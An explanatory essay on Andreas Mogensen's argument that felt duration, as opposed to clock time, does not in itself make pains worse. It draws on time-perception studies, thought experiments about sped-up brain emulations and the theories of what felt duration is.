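# Andreas Mogensen on welfare and felt duration in minds that run at different speeds

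## How long a pain lasts and how long it feels

In philosophy, welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one living it. Pain lowers welfare, and a long pain presumably lowers it more than a short one. But "long" can mean how long the pain lasts by the clock or how long it seems to last while someone is feeling it, and a minute sometimes feels much longer than it is.

Suppose someone has to choose between two equally intense pains. One lasts longer by the clock but feels shorter, while the other is over sooner but feels longer. Some people are quite confident that the person should choose the pain that feels shorter. Their answer fits the felt-time view, on which felt duration rather than clock time determines how much a good or bad experience adds to or takes from welfare. On the rival clock-time view, clock time is the right measure of the experience's duration.

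The choice seems to matter more when minds run at very different speeds than when they are human and run at roughly the same pace. Some animals, or conscious minds on computer hardware, might go through far more felt time in an hour than a human does. Depending on the choice, a pain that lasts a few seconds by the clock in such a mind might be as bad as hours of human pain, or only as bad as a few seconds of it.

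### The paper and its thesis

The fullest treatment of the question is Andreas Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* (2023), which the Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford issued that November as working paper 14-2023. On 22 January 2024, Mogensen posted a summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (Mogensen, 2024), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The practical concern is how to assign moral weights, meaning how much one being's welfare counts against another's when someone sets priorities. The peer-reviewed philosophy journal *Noûs* published a revised version of the paper under the same title on 12 November 2025 (Mogensen, 2025).

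In both versions of the paper, Mogensen considers two experiences that match in intensity, clock time and every other property that bears on their value, except that one feels longer. He argues that we have no good reason to believe that the one that feels longer makes the greater difference to welfare. His argument also applies to mixed views, on which felt duration and clock time both count, because these views imply that if two pains have equal clock time, the one that feels longer is worse.

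Mogensen disputes only the idea that felt duration matters in itself, with other things, such as intensity, held fixed. If slowed time made a pain more intense, the pain would be worse, but because of the added intensity. According to the forum summary, it is an open question whether a different pace of experience tends to come with a different intensity, and Mogensen knows of no good evidence on it.

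In the working paper, Mogensen explicitly disclaims any positive argument for the clock-time view. Mogensen calls that view the natural alternative, and more plausible than it may seem at first, but also gives some credence to the possibility that neither kind of duration has any fundamental importance, and that what makes longer pains worse has nothing essentially to do with time or the experience of it. These remarks do not appear in the journal version, though its argument is just as negative.

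Mogensen also doesn't assume any particular theory of welfare. Hedonists think that only good and bad feelings count, but duration can matter on other theories too. Among philosophers who think welfare consists in getting what one wants, Dale Dorsey gives more weight to desires that a person holds for longer, and Chris Heathwood gives weight to how long a person both wants something and has it. We can ask of either view whether that time should be measured by the clock or by how long it feels.

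Mogensen rejects the view that the choice between the two pains is a matter of taste. Even philosophers who base welfare on a person's own attitudes usually discount an attitude that rests on a misunderstanding of its object. A preference for pains that feel shorter could rest on such a misunderstanding if people are confused about what felt duration is.

### Clock time, judged duration and felt duration

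A valenced experience is a conscious experience that feels good or bad. Mogensen uses pain as his main example and conjectures that what holds for pain holds for other valenced experiences. Some patients on morphine, or with a rare condition called pain asymbolia, appear to feel pain without minding it. If such cases are possible, his argument concerns only unpleasant pain.

Clock time needs a little care because of special relativity. Two observers in relative motion will generally disagree about how much time separates the start of a pain from its end, which might suggest that the pain has no objective duration at all. Mogensen, in the *Noûs* version of *Welfare and Felt Duration*, answers by identifying the pain's objective duration with its proper time, the time that an ideal clock would measure if it travelled along with the sufferer. In the simplest case, where the sufferer moves at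 a steady speed v past an observer who times the pain at t, the proper time is

τ = t × √(1 − v²/c²),

with c the speed of light. If a traveller passes the Earth at six tenths of the speed of light and has a pain of six minutes by the clock in the cabin, observers on Earth will time that pain at seven and a half minutes. They can still work out that the cabin clock advanced by six, and so can everybody else. Proper time along a given path is the same for all observers, and nothing more is needed for a pain to have a definite length.

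Felt duration is harder to define. It differs from judged duration, which is how much time someone believes has passed. A person could be in pain for six minutes but believe before, during and ever after that the pain lasts no more than five. As Mogensen says, she is surely no better off for the mistake, all else being equal. A belief about elapsed time doesn't by itself seem able to make a pain better or worse, so if a subjective kind of duration matters to welfare, it must be part of how the pain feels while it lasts.

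People's judgments of how much time has passed don't always seem to match their sense of how quickly it passed. Someone watching the second hand of a clock may know exactly how much time is passing and still feel it drag. People may also misjudge an interval badly without feeling that it went quickly or slowly.

### What people report about the pace of time

Most psychological research on time perception doesn't help here, because it measures judged duration and often uses "subjective duration" as a synonym. The exception is a smaller body of work on passage-of-time judgments, in which people say how fast or slow time feels. If felt and judged duration were the same, these reports should vary with people's estimates of how long things last.

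Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016), in *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, tested this outside the laboratory. They gave 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties or early seventies smartphones that sounded an alert eight times a day for five days. At each alert, participants estimated the length of three sounds, which lasted between about a third of a second and 1.65 seconds. They also held down a button to produce tones of a set length, then rated from 1 to 7 how fast time was passing compared with the clock. Performance on the timing tasks did not predict these ratings in either age group, but mood did. Time felt faster to people when they were happier and slower when they were sadder. The researchers also tested whether mood or current activity predicted performance on the timing tasks. Only one of 24 analyses reached significance, about what chance alone would produce.

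The design made this clean separation rather easy to find. The ratings were about the moment of the alert, whereas the sounds came afterwards and lasted about a second. A person with a single sense of time could still give unrelated answers about two different periods.

Felt speed and estimated duration are less separate over longer intervals. In *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, Droit-Volet, Monceau and colleagues (2018) had 59 people spend a day at home without clocks and estimate 26 intervals each, most of them between 2 and 8 minutes for one group and between 8 and 32 minutes for the other. This time people rated the speed of time for the same intervals whose length they estimated, and felt speed was the best predictor of the estimate. The slower time had felt, the longer people thought the interval had been. The same researchers had earlier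 found a link at 2 to 8 minutes but none at 3 to 33 seconds.

Martinelli and Droit-Volet (2022), in *Judgment of duration and passage of time in prospective and retrospective conditions*, found a similar divide between judged duration and the felt speed of time. Each of 803 students looked at one dull black-and-white pattern and then answered questions about it. The two judgments had no significant relation for viewing times of 20 to 45 seconds. For 80 to 180 seconds, students who felt time pass faster tended to give shorter estimates, but the link was weak (standardised coefficient −0.19) and left nearly all the variation in estimates unexplained. Boredom predicted the felt speed of time far better, with coefficients of −0.49 for the short viewing times and −0.60 for the long ones.

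Two experiments by the psychologist Daniel Bratzke, both using stimuli of at most six seconds, give conflicting evidence on whether how long something seems to last is linked to how fast time seems to pass. In Bratzke (2025), *Do "auditory" and "visual" time really feel the same?*, 67 people heard tones or saw blue squares for 0.2 to 5 seconds. The longer a stimulus seemed, the more slowly time seemed to pass, with moderate to strong correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. People answered both questions side by side on the same screen, which may have encouraged them to answer consistently. In Bratzke (2026), *Emotional pictures and time*, 87 people looked at pictures for 2, 4 or 6 seconds and made the two judgments in separate halves of the session. Arousing pictures made time feel faster than calm ones did, with mean ratings of 5.32 and 4.98 on a ten-point scale, but the mean estimates of duration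 were almost the same, at 3.60 and 3.59 seconds.

Reports of felt and judged duration are partly correlated over a range of durations that includes a six-minute pain, so the two aren't entirely unrelated. But Mogensen's distinction holds as long as one can change while the other stays the same, and the picture experiment is a fairly direct example of that.

It is also unclear whether passage-of-time reports describe a feeling at all. John Wearden, who co-wrote the smartphone study, had raised this doubt years earlier in an interview with Loveday and Sutton (2012), *Time is all you've got*. He described a questionnaire in which people told stories of time flying. Typically, they had been at a club, looked at a watch and discovered that it was four in the morning. They had inferred from the watch that time must have gone quickly. "They didn't feel it passing quickly when they were having fun,"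 Wearden said. He and three colleagues repeated the warning in print in 2014, and Mogensen cites it as a reason to distrust quick intuitions about felt duration. If people regularly mistake an inference for a feeling, they may not know very well what they mean when they say that felt duration matters.

The warning is mostly about time seeming to pass quickly. Wearden grants in the same interview that it is easy to give people a real sense of time dragging, for instance by putting them in a slow supermarket queue, and dragging is what matters for pain. Bratzke's picture experiment is also some evidence against distrusting such reports in general. Participants' duration estimates were the same, so they could not have inferred from them that time was passing at a different speed. Bratzke takes this as a sign that the ratings reflect an actual experience, but also notes that the arousing pictures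 more often showed people or animals, which may have contributed to the effect.

### Comparing one mind's felt time with another's

People in all of these studies report whether time feels faster or slower than usual. Such reports are no use for comparing a human with a hummingbird, or with a digital copy of a human brain on very fast hardware. Each presumably finds its own ordinary pace neither fast nor slow, so each would give the same answer if it could answer at all. So it isn't obvious what it could mean for one of them to feel more time pass than another in the same hour.

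One way to compare felt duration between two minds is to imagine stepping into the other mind and noticing that the world had slowed down. In the working paper, Mogensen thinks this works in only a few cases. Nobody knows what it would mean to take on a hummingbird's point of view while keeping enough of their own to notice the difference, and they would learn next to nothing about hummingbirds from whatever they pictured.

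Mogensen proposes a less direct method. The first step is to find the psychological variables whose changes within a single person make time feel unusually slow or fast. The second is to check whether the normal values of those variables differ between kinds of mind. Suppose, for example, that some variable is usually 10 in humans, and that time feels slow to them whenever it rises to 20. If the same variable is normally 20 in another species, then its members normally experience more felt time per hour than humans do, although time never seems slow to them.

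There may be more than one such variable. Mogensen warns that felt duration may not be a single thing, and that the different things it might be could differ in whether they matter to welfare. The method also works only if felt duration depends on the variable's level. If time drags for humans only because the variable has departed from its usual value, then a creature whose usual value is 20 has no extra felt time, and comparing usual values would not measure anything that anyone feels. Whether the level or the departure matters depends on what felt duration is, and philosophers have competing theories of that.

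The working paper also considers a mind that can feel pain but can't remember anything from even a second ago. Some of its pains last one minute and some last two, but it can't tell the difference, and in an obvious sense the two-minute pains don't feel any longer to it. Yet two minutes of pain are surely worse for it than one. On the face of it, this refutes the felt-time view, since the pains seem to differ in badness but not in felt duration.

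Mogensen opposes the felt-time view but doesn't think the refutation works. It assumes that the felt duration of a stretch of time is how long the whole stretch feels to someone who takes it in all at once, and arguably even humans never take in a whole minute that way. Most philosophers of time perception hold that at any instant a person is aware of a short stretch of time, the specious present, which is why people can see motion rather than infer it. The specious present is typically estimated to last less than a second. A minute is far too long to fit inside it, so the felt duration of a minute can instead be the sum of the felt durations of its short parts. The forgetful mind has about twice as many of these parts in two minutes as in one, whether or not it can remember them, so a defender of the felt-time view can agree that its longer pains are worse.

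On this understanding, felt duration also differs from what the studies of longer intervals measured. Droit-Volet and colleagues suggest that people judge an interval of several minutes partly by recalling what happened in it, and that the sense of how fast it went affects that judgment. The forgetful mind could do none of this, but its pains would still have a felt duration.

How to add up the parts of an experience depends on what those parts are. If experience comes in discrete units, like the frames of a film, counting them might be enough. If it is continuous, there are no units to count, and we would need some other way to find the total.

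## The case for counting felt time, and Mogensen's replies

Philosophers often assess how well a life goes from the point of view of the person living it. If a pain is bad because of what it is like for her, then how long it feels to her seems to matter more than how long it lasts by the clock. In the working paper, Mogensen accepts that this makes the felt-time view intuitive, and illustrates it with the narrator's remark in Terry Pratchett's novel *Truckers* that to a mayfly "a single hour may last as long as a century". On the felt-time view, such a mayfly would have a very long life, although it dies within a day.

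But appealing to someone's point of view doesn't by itself show that felt duration counts. A mistaken belief about how long a pain has lasted is also part of someone's point of view, and it doesn't make the pain any shorter. So defenders of the felt-time view need a further reason to think that the length of a pain depends on the sufferer's perspective.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the intuition into an explicit principle. They imagine an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the brain it came from. The emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while it watches, through a camera, a dropped coffee mug sink slowly to the floor. One second by the clock is about 17 minutes for the emulation. If a court sentences it to four years in prison, the sentence could mean four years by the clock, which the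 emulation would experience as about four thousand years, or four years of its own time, which would be over in a day and a half. And if the emulation and a human are both in pain, perhaps it is more urgent to help the emulation, because each second of delay feels much longer to it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Subjective Rate of Time is that whenever the length of an experience matters morally in itself, we should measure that length in subjective time. They acknowledge that they don't argue for the principle. They also distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of how fast time is going. A stimulant may make someone's thoughts race, but they doubt that it adds any subjective time, because the brain's basic computations probably run at about the same speed as before. They seem to measure subjective time by the speed of computation, and to assume that a mind computing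 a thousand times faster has a thousand times as much of it. Whether it also has a thousand times as much felt duration depends on what felt duration is.

### The analogy with intensity

Schukraft (2020) does argue for counting felt time, in *The Subjective Experience of Time*. Schukraft was comparing the welfare of different species for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and thought it about 70% likely that they differ in felt time in morally relevant ways. The argument starts with two subjects who receive electric shocks of the same strength, though one may feel much more pain than the other. The moral importance of the pain depends on how bad it feels, not on the strength of the shock. Schukraft also treats the badness of a pain as its intensity multiplied by its duration. If the intensity is measured as the subject feels it, it seems arbitrary to measure the duration by a clock.

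Mogensen didn't discuss this argument in the working paper, but replied to it in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. He argues that the parallel with intensity gives us a reason to time the sensation instead of the stimulus that causes it, but no reason to prefer felt time to clock time. When you touch a hot stove, the intensity of the burning sensation matters in itself, and the temperature of the stove doesn't. Similarly, if your hand touches the stove for half a second and the burning sensation lasts ten minutes, we should care about the ten minutes, which we can measure with a clock.

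For the analogy to support counting felt duration, Schukraft would have to distinguish how intense a sensation is from how intense it seems, and say that only the latter matters. Mogensen doubts that this distinction makes sense, because there may be no fact about how intense a pain is beyond how intense it feels. A pain's clock duration, by contrast, can differ from how long it feels.

This reply defeats the analogy as Schukraft states it, but a defender of felt time could start from the same contrast. If the intensity of a pain is entirely a matter of how it feels, perhaps the amount of pain is too, and the clock only marks when the pain starts and stops. That would need its own argument. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis that defends felt time against Mogensen, also finds Schukraft's analogy incomplete, because it neglects an obvious reason for caring about duration,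 namely that duration measures how much of an experience there is. The analogy also seems irrelevant to theories of welfare other than hedonism.

Schukraft's way of deciding which differences in felt time are real has a further problem. Schukraft treats the slowness of a boring day as an illusion, because the world doesn't appear in slow motion to a bored person. A difference is real when someone has more subjective moments per unit of clock time. But Schukraft also suggests that we can tell the two apart by asking whether the difference is morally relevant. That would make real differences in felt time matter morally by definition. Counting subjective moments is a more useful criterion, since it leaves open whether having more of them makes a pain worse.

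### Simone and her copies

Thought experiments about speeding up a mind do more to support the felt-time view than the analogy does. Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, asks the reader to choose between two sessions of pain, each an hour long by the clock and equally intense throughout. Just before one of them, someone doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be subjectively just like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks common sense tells us to choose the other session, and to prefer the pain that feels shorter even when the clock durations differ. (Lee goes on to argue that no extended experience has a felt duration of its own, so this preference may have nothing to rest on.)

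In Lee's case, the clock durations are equal and the felt durations differ. Mogensen considers the reverse case, and reports that many people find it the strongest support for the felt-time view. Tiny probes enter the nervous system of a woman called Simone at birth and record all her neural activity down to the molecular level. After her death, people use the recordings to build a digital simulation of her lifetime of brain activity. They run it several times on hardware set to different clock speeds, so some runs take less than an hour and others take decades.

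Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain or computer is made of. Each run then creates a new person who has exactly the experiences that Simone had. He also assumes that a different clock speed changes how much clock time the experiences themselves fill, rather than only the length of the gaps between them.

Suppose Simone lived to be eighty. A copy that goes through the same life in an hour runs about 700,000 times faster than she did, so a headache that lasted her six hours is over in about three hundredths of a second by the clock. The copy still remembers the same long afternoon in a dark room and wishes just as much that the pain would stop. It could not tell from its experience that it runs faster. But on the clock-time view, its headache is close to harmless and its pleasures are worth almost nothing.

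The argument from this case to the felt-time view rests on two claims. The equality claim is that Simone and all her copies are equally well off, at least in the part of their lifetime welfare that depends only on how their experiences feel. The explanation claim is that the best explanation of this equality is that felt duration is the right measure of how long good and bad experiences last. The explanation claim has some appeal, because felt duration is the same in all these lives while clock time varies enormously.

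Mogensen thinks we shouldn't believe the equality claim, and tries to rebut two arguments for it. One is based on the lives being indistinguishable to the people living them, and the other on the same computation taking place in each. Even if both arguments fail, the equality claim could still be true, and some people may find it more obvious than any argument for it. In the working paper, Mogensen admits that the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to give up.

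### Lives that feel the same from the inside

The argument from indistinguishability needs the principle that two experiences contribute equally to welfare if the people having them can't tell them apart. Whether this is plausible depends on what "can't tell them apart" means. Suppose one person has six minutes of pain, and another has one minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes. In the last minute, neither could tell which experience they were having. But the single minute is clearly not as bad, and during the first five minutes it would have been easy to tell the difference.

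Mogensen therefore requires the experiences to be indistinguishable at every point. Neither person can be in a position to know, at any time during her experience and from how it feels to her then, that it has a feature the other experience lacks at the same point. One could object that experiences might seem alike and still differ in how bad they are, since the philosopher Timothy Williamson's work suggests that people can't always tell even whether they are in pain. Mogensen sets that controversy aside and asks instead what "the same point" means when two experiences take different amounts of time.

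The definition needs a mapping that pairs each moment of one experience with a moment of the other. We could start a stopwatch at the beginning of each life and pair the moments at which the stopwatches show the same time. Half an hour in, the fast copy is forty years old and Simone is a newborn. Their experiences are nothing alike, so the lives are not indistinguishable on this mapping. A defender of felt time can fairly object that pairing moments by the clock assumes that clock time is what matters.

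But if we pair moments by how much felt time has passed, so that the copy's fortieth birthday is matched with Simone's, we seem to assume that felt time is what matters. The lives are then indistinguishable only because we chose the mapping that suits the felt-time view. So we can't use either mapping to settle the dispute without begging the question.

A more neutral option is to count two experiences as indistinguishable if their moments can be paired one-to-one so that nobody can tell the paired moments apart, without specifying what kind of time the pairing must preserve. The experiences of Simone and her copies pass this test, but Mogensen objects that some experiences of plainly unequal value pass it too.

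Imagine a mind that comes into existence, feels a perfectly uniform pain for one second and then ceases to exist. It has no memory beyond the few milliseconds it needs for a specious present, so every moment feels exactly like every other. Now imagine that the same mind instead feels the same pain for two seconds. Pair each time t in the shorter pain with the time

f(t) = 2t

in the longer one. The moment a quarter of a second into the shorter pain goes with the moment half a second into the longer one, the end of one goes with the end of the other, and no moment is left over in either. The mind can't tell any of the paired moments apart, so the two pains are indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse, being exactly like the other at every point and twice as long.

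Defenders of the felt-time view will agree that it is worse, because its short parts add up to twice as much felt duration, as with the forgetful mind's two-minute pain. The example therefore doesn't support clock time over felt time. It refutes only the principle that indistinguishable experiences are equal in value, at least when "indistinguishable" means that some suitable mapping exists. The felt-time view doesn't depend on that principle, although this argument for the equality claim does.

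Ten years earlier, Lee had used the same kind of mapping to compare five and fifteen minutes of uniform pain, pairing each time t in the shorter pain with 3t in the longer one. Lee drew a more radical conclusion, because Lee thinks that how an extended experience feels depends entirely on how its individual moments feel, and that clock duration makes no difference. If so, there is no intrinsic experiential difference between the two pains. Lee finds this paradoxical but accepts it, and suggests that we may have to revise our preferences about amounts of pain. Readers who are less confident in Lee's view than in the claim that fifteen minutes of pain are worse than five will side with Mogensen.

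In the comments on the forum summary, a reader questioned whether the mapping test is a sensible account of indistinguishability. If two ranges of numbers were mathematically indistinguishable whenever a one-to-one mapping existed between the numbers in them, the numbers from 0 to 1 would be indistinguishable from the numbers from 0 to 2, which is false. Perhaps Mogensen's definition seems plausible only because of the same mistake. The counterexample would then show that the definition is bad, but nothing about experiences that really are indistinguishable.

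Mogensen answers that the definition requires more than a one-to-one mapping, because the subject must also be unable to tell the paired moments apart. If we add a similar condition to the mathematical version and require the paired numbers to be indistinguishable, the problem seems to go away, since ½ and 1 are easy to tell apart. I think this answers the objection as stated, but comparing moments in pairs still can't reveal how long the whole experience is. A stricter definition would have to bring length back in, and we would again have to decide which kind of length to use.

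### The same computation

One might get around this by comparing what the minds compute. If a computer runs the mind with the uniform pain at a constant speed, two seconds of pain take twice as many steps as one second. Simone's simulated copies, by contrast, all go through the same steps in the same order. So one could stop relying on indistinguishability and say that the copies are equally well off because each run performs the same computation.

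The idea draws on the standard model of computation, the Turing machine, an abstract machine that moves from one configuration to the next according to fixed rules. The starting configuration and the rules determine the whole sequence, and the model doesn't represent how long the machine stays in each configuration or takes to reach the next one. If a mind is essentially a computation of this kind, the time it takes to run on actual hardware shouldn't affect what the mind is like, and so shouldn't affect its welfare.

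Mogensen thinks this makes too much of a familiar limitation of the model. Critics of computational theories of mind, such as Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, have long objected that thinking takes place in real time and that a Turing machine leaves this out. Defenders reply that we can add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. Both sides accept that a complete account of the mind would include timing. Conscious experience also unfolds in time, so a model that omits time is presumably an incomplete account of consciousness. We therefore can't infer from the omission that time makes no difference to welfare.

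A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the argument doesn't need Turing machines. The commenter described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, except that everything in one happens twice as fast, with signals travelling at twice the speed and half as much time between neuron firings. The commenter thought that, on any plausible theory of consciousness and value, the two brains should have the same hedonistic value, meaning value in terms of pleasure and pain. The value of getting what one wants is different, because a person who wants to marry, have children and see less suffering in the world doesn't get twice as much from these things by having twice as much felt time, at least not in any straightforward way.

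Mogensen replied that the same objection applies to any argument that starts from a model without time in it, whether or not the model is computational. But Mogensen conceded that this gives no positive reason to think the two brains differ in welfare. It shows only that one argument for their equal welfare is bad. The commenter then asked which facts about consciousness a timeless model fails to explain. Mogensen pointed only to the fact that experience unfolds in time, and agreed that we might doubt whether the way it unfolds in clock time matters ethically.

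I think the two-brains case still has intuitive force after this reply. Someone who already finds it obvious that the brains are equally well off has little reason to change their mind because timeless models are incomplete. Mogensen's reply works better against people who thought the theory of computation had settled the question.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to supply the missing reason. Its author concedes that if we look for the source of value at each moment, the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to distinguish from a delusion. The thesis therefore suggests that we think of welfare as the amount of value that goes to a given amount of subject, rather than the amount the universe contains. A change in felt time would change that ratio. But this requires us to separate a subject from her feelings well enough to measure one against the other. According to the thesis, Mogensen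 responds that we are our feelings, so the same experiences make up both the subject and her welfare. The author admits that complications follow.

### Perhaps neither duration matters

Suppose that the equality claim is true, and that Simone and her copies are equally well off. Clock time then can't be what fundamentally matters, because it differs so much between their lives. In the working paper, Mogensen also disputes the explanation claim, which says that felt time is what matters instead. We would still need to understand why felt duration should make a pain worse, and he argues that the available theories of felt duration don't explain this.

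Perhaps neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. The length of a pain might normally be a sign of deeper properties that determine how bad it is. Experiences that are indistinguishable, or that involve the same computation, might share these properties, which would explain why Simone's copies are equally well off. But two pains with the same felt duration might not share them, and then felt duration would be the wrong measure even though it gives the right answer about Simone. Mogensen doesn't say what the deeper properties are, so this possibility reveals a gap in the argument for felt time more than it provides a rival theory.

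In the *Noûs* version, Mogensen no longer disputes the explanation claim, and grants for the sake of argument that it is plausible if the equality claim is. His case therefore depends much more on his replies about indistinguishability and computation. A reader who still finds it obvious that the copies are equally well off would have good reason to accept the felt-time view. On the working paper's argument, that reader could instead deny that felt duration explains why the copies are equally well off, but would have to give up the clock-time view too.

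## Mogensen's argument from theories of felt duration

Mogensen's main argument against the felt-time view, which doesn't depend on simulated lives, starts from how hard it is to say what felt duration is once we set aside beliefs about how much time went by. Mogensen therefore suggests working out what felt duration consists in before deciding whether it matters. If it turns out to be something nobody would care about under a plainer description, our intuition in favour of felt time probably came from having only a vague idea of it.

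The argument needs theories of what felt duration is, not just of what produces it. Traffic jams cause anger, but anger could matter even if traffic jams don't. Similarly, if racing thoughts only caused a feeling of slowness, the feeling could matter even if the thoughts didn't. So Mogensen considers two theories that identify felt duration with some more familiar feature of experience. He finds both attractive, and argues that felt duration doesn't in itself make a pain worse on either theory. Both theories could be true, since time might feel slow for different reasons in different cases.

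### The speed of thought

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips build the cognitivist theory on the idea that we might well feel time passing slowly if we noticed our minds going faster than the world around us. If time itself slowed down, our thoughts would slow down too, and we would presumably notice nothing. According to them, an event feels longer when more conscious thinking than usual goes on between its start and its end.

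Their main examples are people in mortal danger. In 1977, Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti published interviews with survivors of accidents and similar emergencies. One student had lost control of the steering at 60 miles per hour. The car took a few seconds to stop, but to the student it seemed like five minutes. Most interviewees said their thoughts had sped up, and one explained, much as the cognitivists do, that movements seemed extremely slow in relation to such rapid thinking. Arstila sees good reason to believe these reports, because people in such emergencies often manage a complicated series of deliberate actions in very little time.

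There are other explanations. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four current hypotheses about what extreme stress does: the senses record more data, the brain samples more of it, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores it more densely. Arstila and Phillips favour faster processing.

Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether frightened people see more detail per second, much as a slow-motion camera records more frames. They dropped volunteers backwards from an amusement park tower into a net 31 metres below, a fall of 2.49 seconds. Each volunteer wore a forearm display that alternated between a number and its negative image. At high speeds, the two images blend into a uniform glow. Before the fall, the researchers measured the speed at which each volunteer could no longer read the number,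 and set the display slightly faster. If fear made people see more detail per second, they should have been able to read the number as they fell.

The volunteers did no better on the reading test while falling than people who took it on the ground. But the fall did seem long afterwards. Seven volunteers first watched somebody else fall, then pictured the drop and timed it with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. When they timed their memory of their own fall, the average was 2.96 seconds, or 36% longer. If their vision had sped up by the same 36%, they should have scored about 79% on the reading test, far more than they did. Stetson and colleagues concluded that time doesn't slow down during a frightening event, but that people form richer memories when they are afraid, which makes the event seem longer when they recall it.

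The cognitivist theory is compatible with this result because it doesn't predict sharper vision. Arstila thinks people have more time to think about each snapshot of the fall, but don't take in more snapshots. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, since it didn't measure how fast people were thinking, and the stopwatch recorded only a remembered duration. If the memory explanation is correct, the fall may never have felt long while it was happening, and accident reports would be poor evidence about felt duration.

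If the cognitivists are right and two people have equally intense ten-second cramps, the cramp feels longer to the one who is thinking twice as fast. Mogensen finds it implausible that this alone makes the cramp worse. It is hard to see why anyone would care how many thoughts accompany a pain unless they already believed that felt duration matters and that it consists in the number of thoughts.

Attention, expectation and a tendency to imagine the worst all affect how much something hurts, so faster thinking could still make a pain more intense. The argument, however, holds intensity fixed. In the working paper, Mogensen adds that we don't know which way the effect would go, because someone who can shift attention more quickly might dwell on the pain either more or less.

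### Would pain also look unimportant?

One might object that this way of arguing proves too much. Pain described purely in terms of nerve cells and chemical signals would also seem unimportant to us, but nobody concludes from this that pain is unimportant. So perhaps the relative speed of thought seems unimportant only because we fail to recognise felt duration under that description.

Mogensen thinks the two cases differ. Many philosophers hold that there is a gap between our physical concepts of the brain and our concepts of how things feel. Someone could know every fact about the nerve cells and still be unable to infer what the pain is like. This would explain why the neural description doesn't move us, even if it describes the same thing. The cognitivist theory explains one aspect of conscious experience in terms of others, such as thoughts and perceptions, so no such gap could explain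 a similar reaction to it. In the *Noûs* version, Mogensen also points out that only about half of philosophers think pain is nothing more than a physical process, and that those who do face a real challenge in explaining why it matters so much.

His other reason is that we know well what pain is like but have only a tenuous grasp of felt duration. He concludes that a theory of felt duration should guide our judgments about its importance, rather than the reverse. This is less convincing for the feeling that time is dragging, which even Wearden accepts as real. Someone who has lain awake with toothache may think they know that feeling about as well as they know the pain. They could argue that since the dragging matters and the relative speed of thought doesn't, the cognitivist theory must be wrong about what the dragging is. How persuasive Mogensen's argument is depends on whether we are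 more confident in the theory or in the importance of the feeling.

Defenders of felt time who accept the cognitivist theory face a further problem, because they need to say how much thought has taken place and there may be no natural unit for it. Psychologists who study human working memory often count "chunks", pieces of information that the mind handles as meaningful wholes, such as the word "apple" or the number 1492. But they have no precise definition of a chunk. This may not matter much when comparing two humans, whose minds are similar. But asking which of two very different minds had more thoughts may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. If the badness of a pain depended on the answer, we might be unable to compare the welfare of different species.

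The theory also explains little about animals whose eyes detect faster flicker than ours, because it concerns the speed of thought, not the sharpness of perception. Explaining how such animals might have more felt time requires a theory of perception.

### Frames of experience

In the nineteenth century, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested that experience consists of separate moments, and that we measure time by how fast they follow one another. He speculated that a creature with much shorter moments than ours might watch a shotgun shell fly through the air, while one with much longer moments might see mountains form. In 2014, Carla Merino-Rajme defended a modern version, the quantum theory of felt duration, on which experience is made up of discrete experiential frames. Each frame presents one specious present and feels as though it takes one unit of time, so an event feels longer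 when our perception of it contains more frames.

Merino-Rajme thinks that people have a rough sense of how many frames have gone by, much as they can estimate the number of people in a room at a glance. Mogensen finds this implausible, since most of us never notice any frames. He suggests that the theory doesn't need this assumption. If each frame feels like one unit of time, then more frames add up to more felt time, whether or not anyone keeps track of them. People could still notice a change of speed indirectly. If the frames became shorter, for example, people might start to see small turns in a fly's path that usually blur together.

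The theory depends on the evidence for perceptual frames, some of which comes from the wagon wheel illusion. In films, a wheel can appear to spin backwards because it turns almost a full circle between frames. Some people see a similar illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light, which suggests that vision also works by sampling.

In a more elaborate experiment, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019, *Feature integration within discrete time windows*) showed people a vertical line, followed by pairs of lines farther and farther out, so that two streams of lines seemed to spread from the centre. When the lower half of the first line was shifted slightly to one side, people saw the shift in the later lines, although those lines were straight. If a later line was shifted the opposite way, the two shifts cancelled out. People couldn't report the two shifts separately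 even when they knew about both and tried.

The timing suggests frames. A shift at the start and an opposite one 330 milliseconds later cancelled out. When the researchers added a third shift at 490 milliseconds, people could report it separately, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. If the visual system continuously blended whatever happened close together, the second and third shifts should have blended more easily than the first and second. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the first two fell within one window and the third in the next. The windows lasted between about 290 and 450 milliseconds, depending on the person.

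But a frame can combine information without determining how long anything feels. In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) give a different account of duration, on which the brain unconsciously works out how long an event lasted and attaches the answer to the finished percept as a kind of label, as it does with colour. Frames could then differ in how long they present things as lasting. Someone can therefore accept the evidence for frames and still reject the quantum theory.

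The evidence for frames is also disputed. White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, reviewed it and found no consistent support for any particular frame length. An influential proposal from the 1950s put the length at about 100 milliseconds, which would give 600 frames in a minute of pain, whereas frames of 450 milliseconds would give about 133. Everything within a frame is supposed to seem simultaneous, yet people can hear two sounds as separate when they are only about five milliseconds apart. White argues that many of the effects cited as evidence for frames may come from particular processes in vision rather than from frames of conscious experience. Rhythms in brain activity don't show that experience itself is divided into frames.

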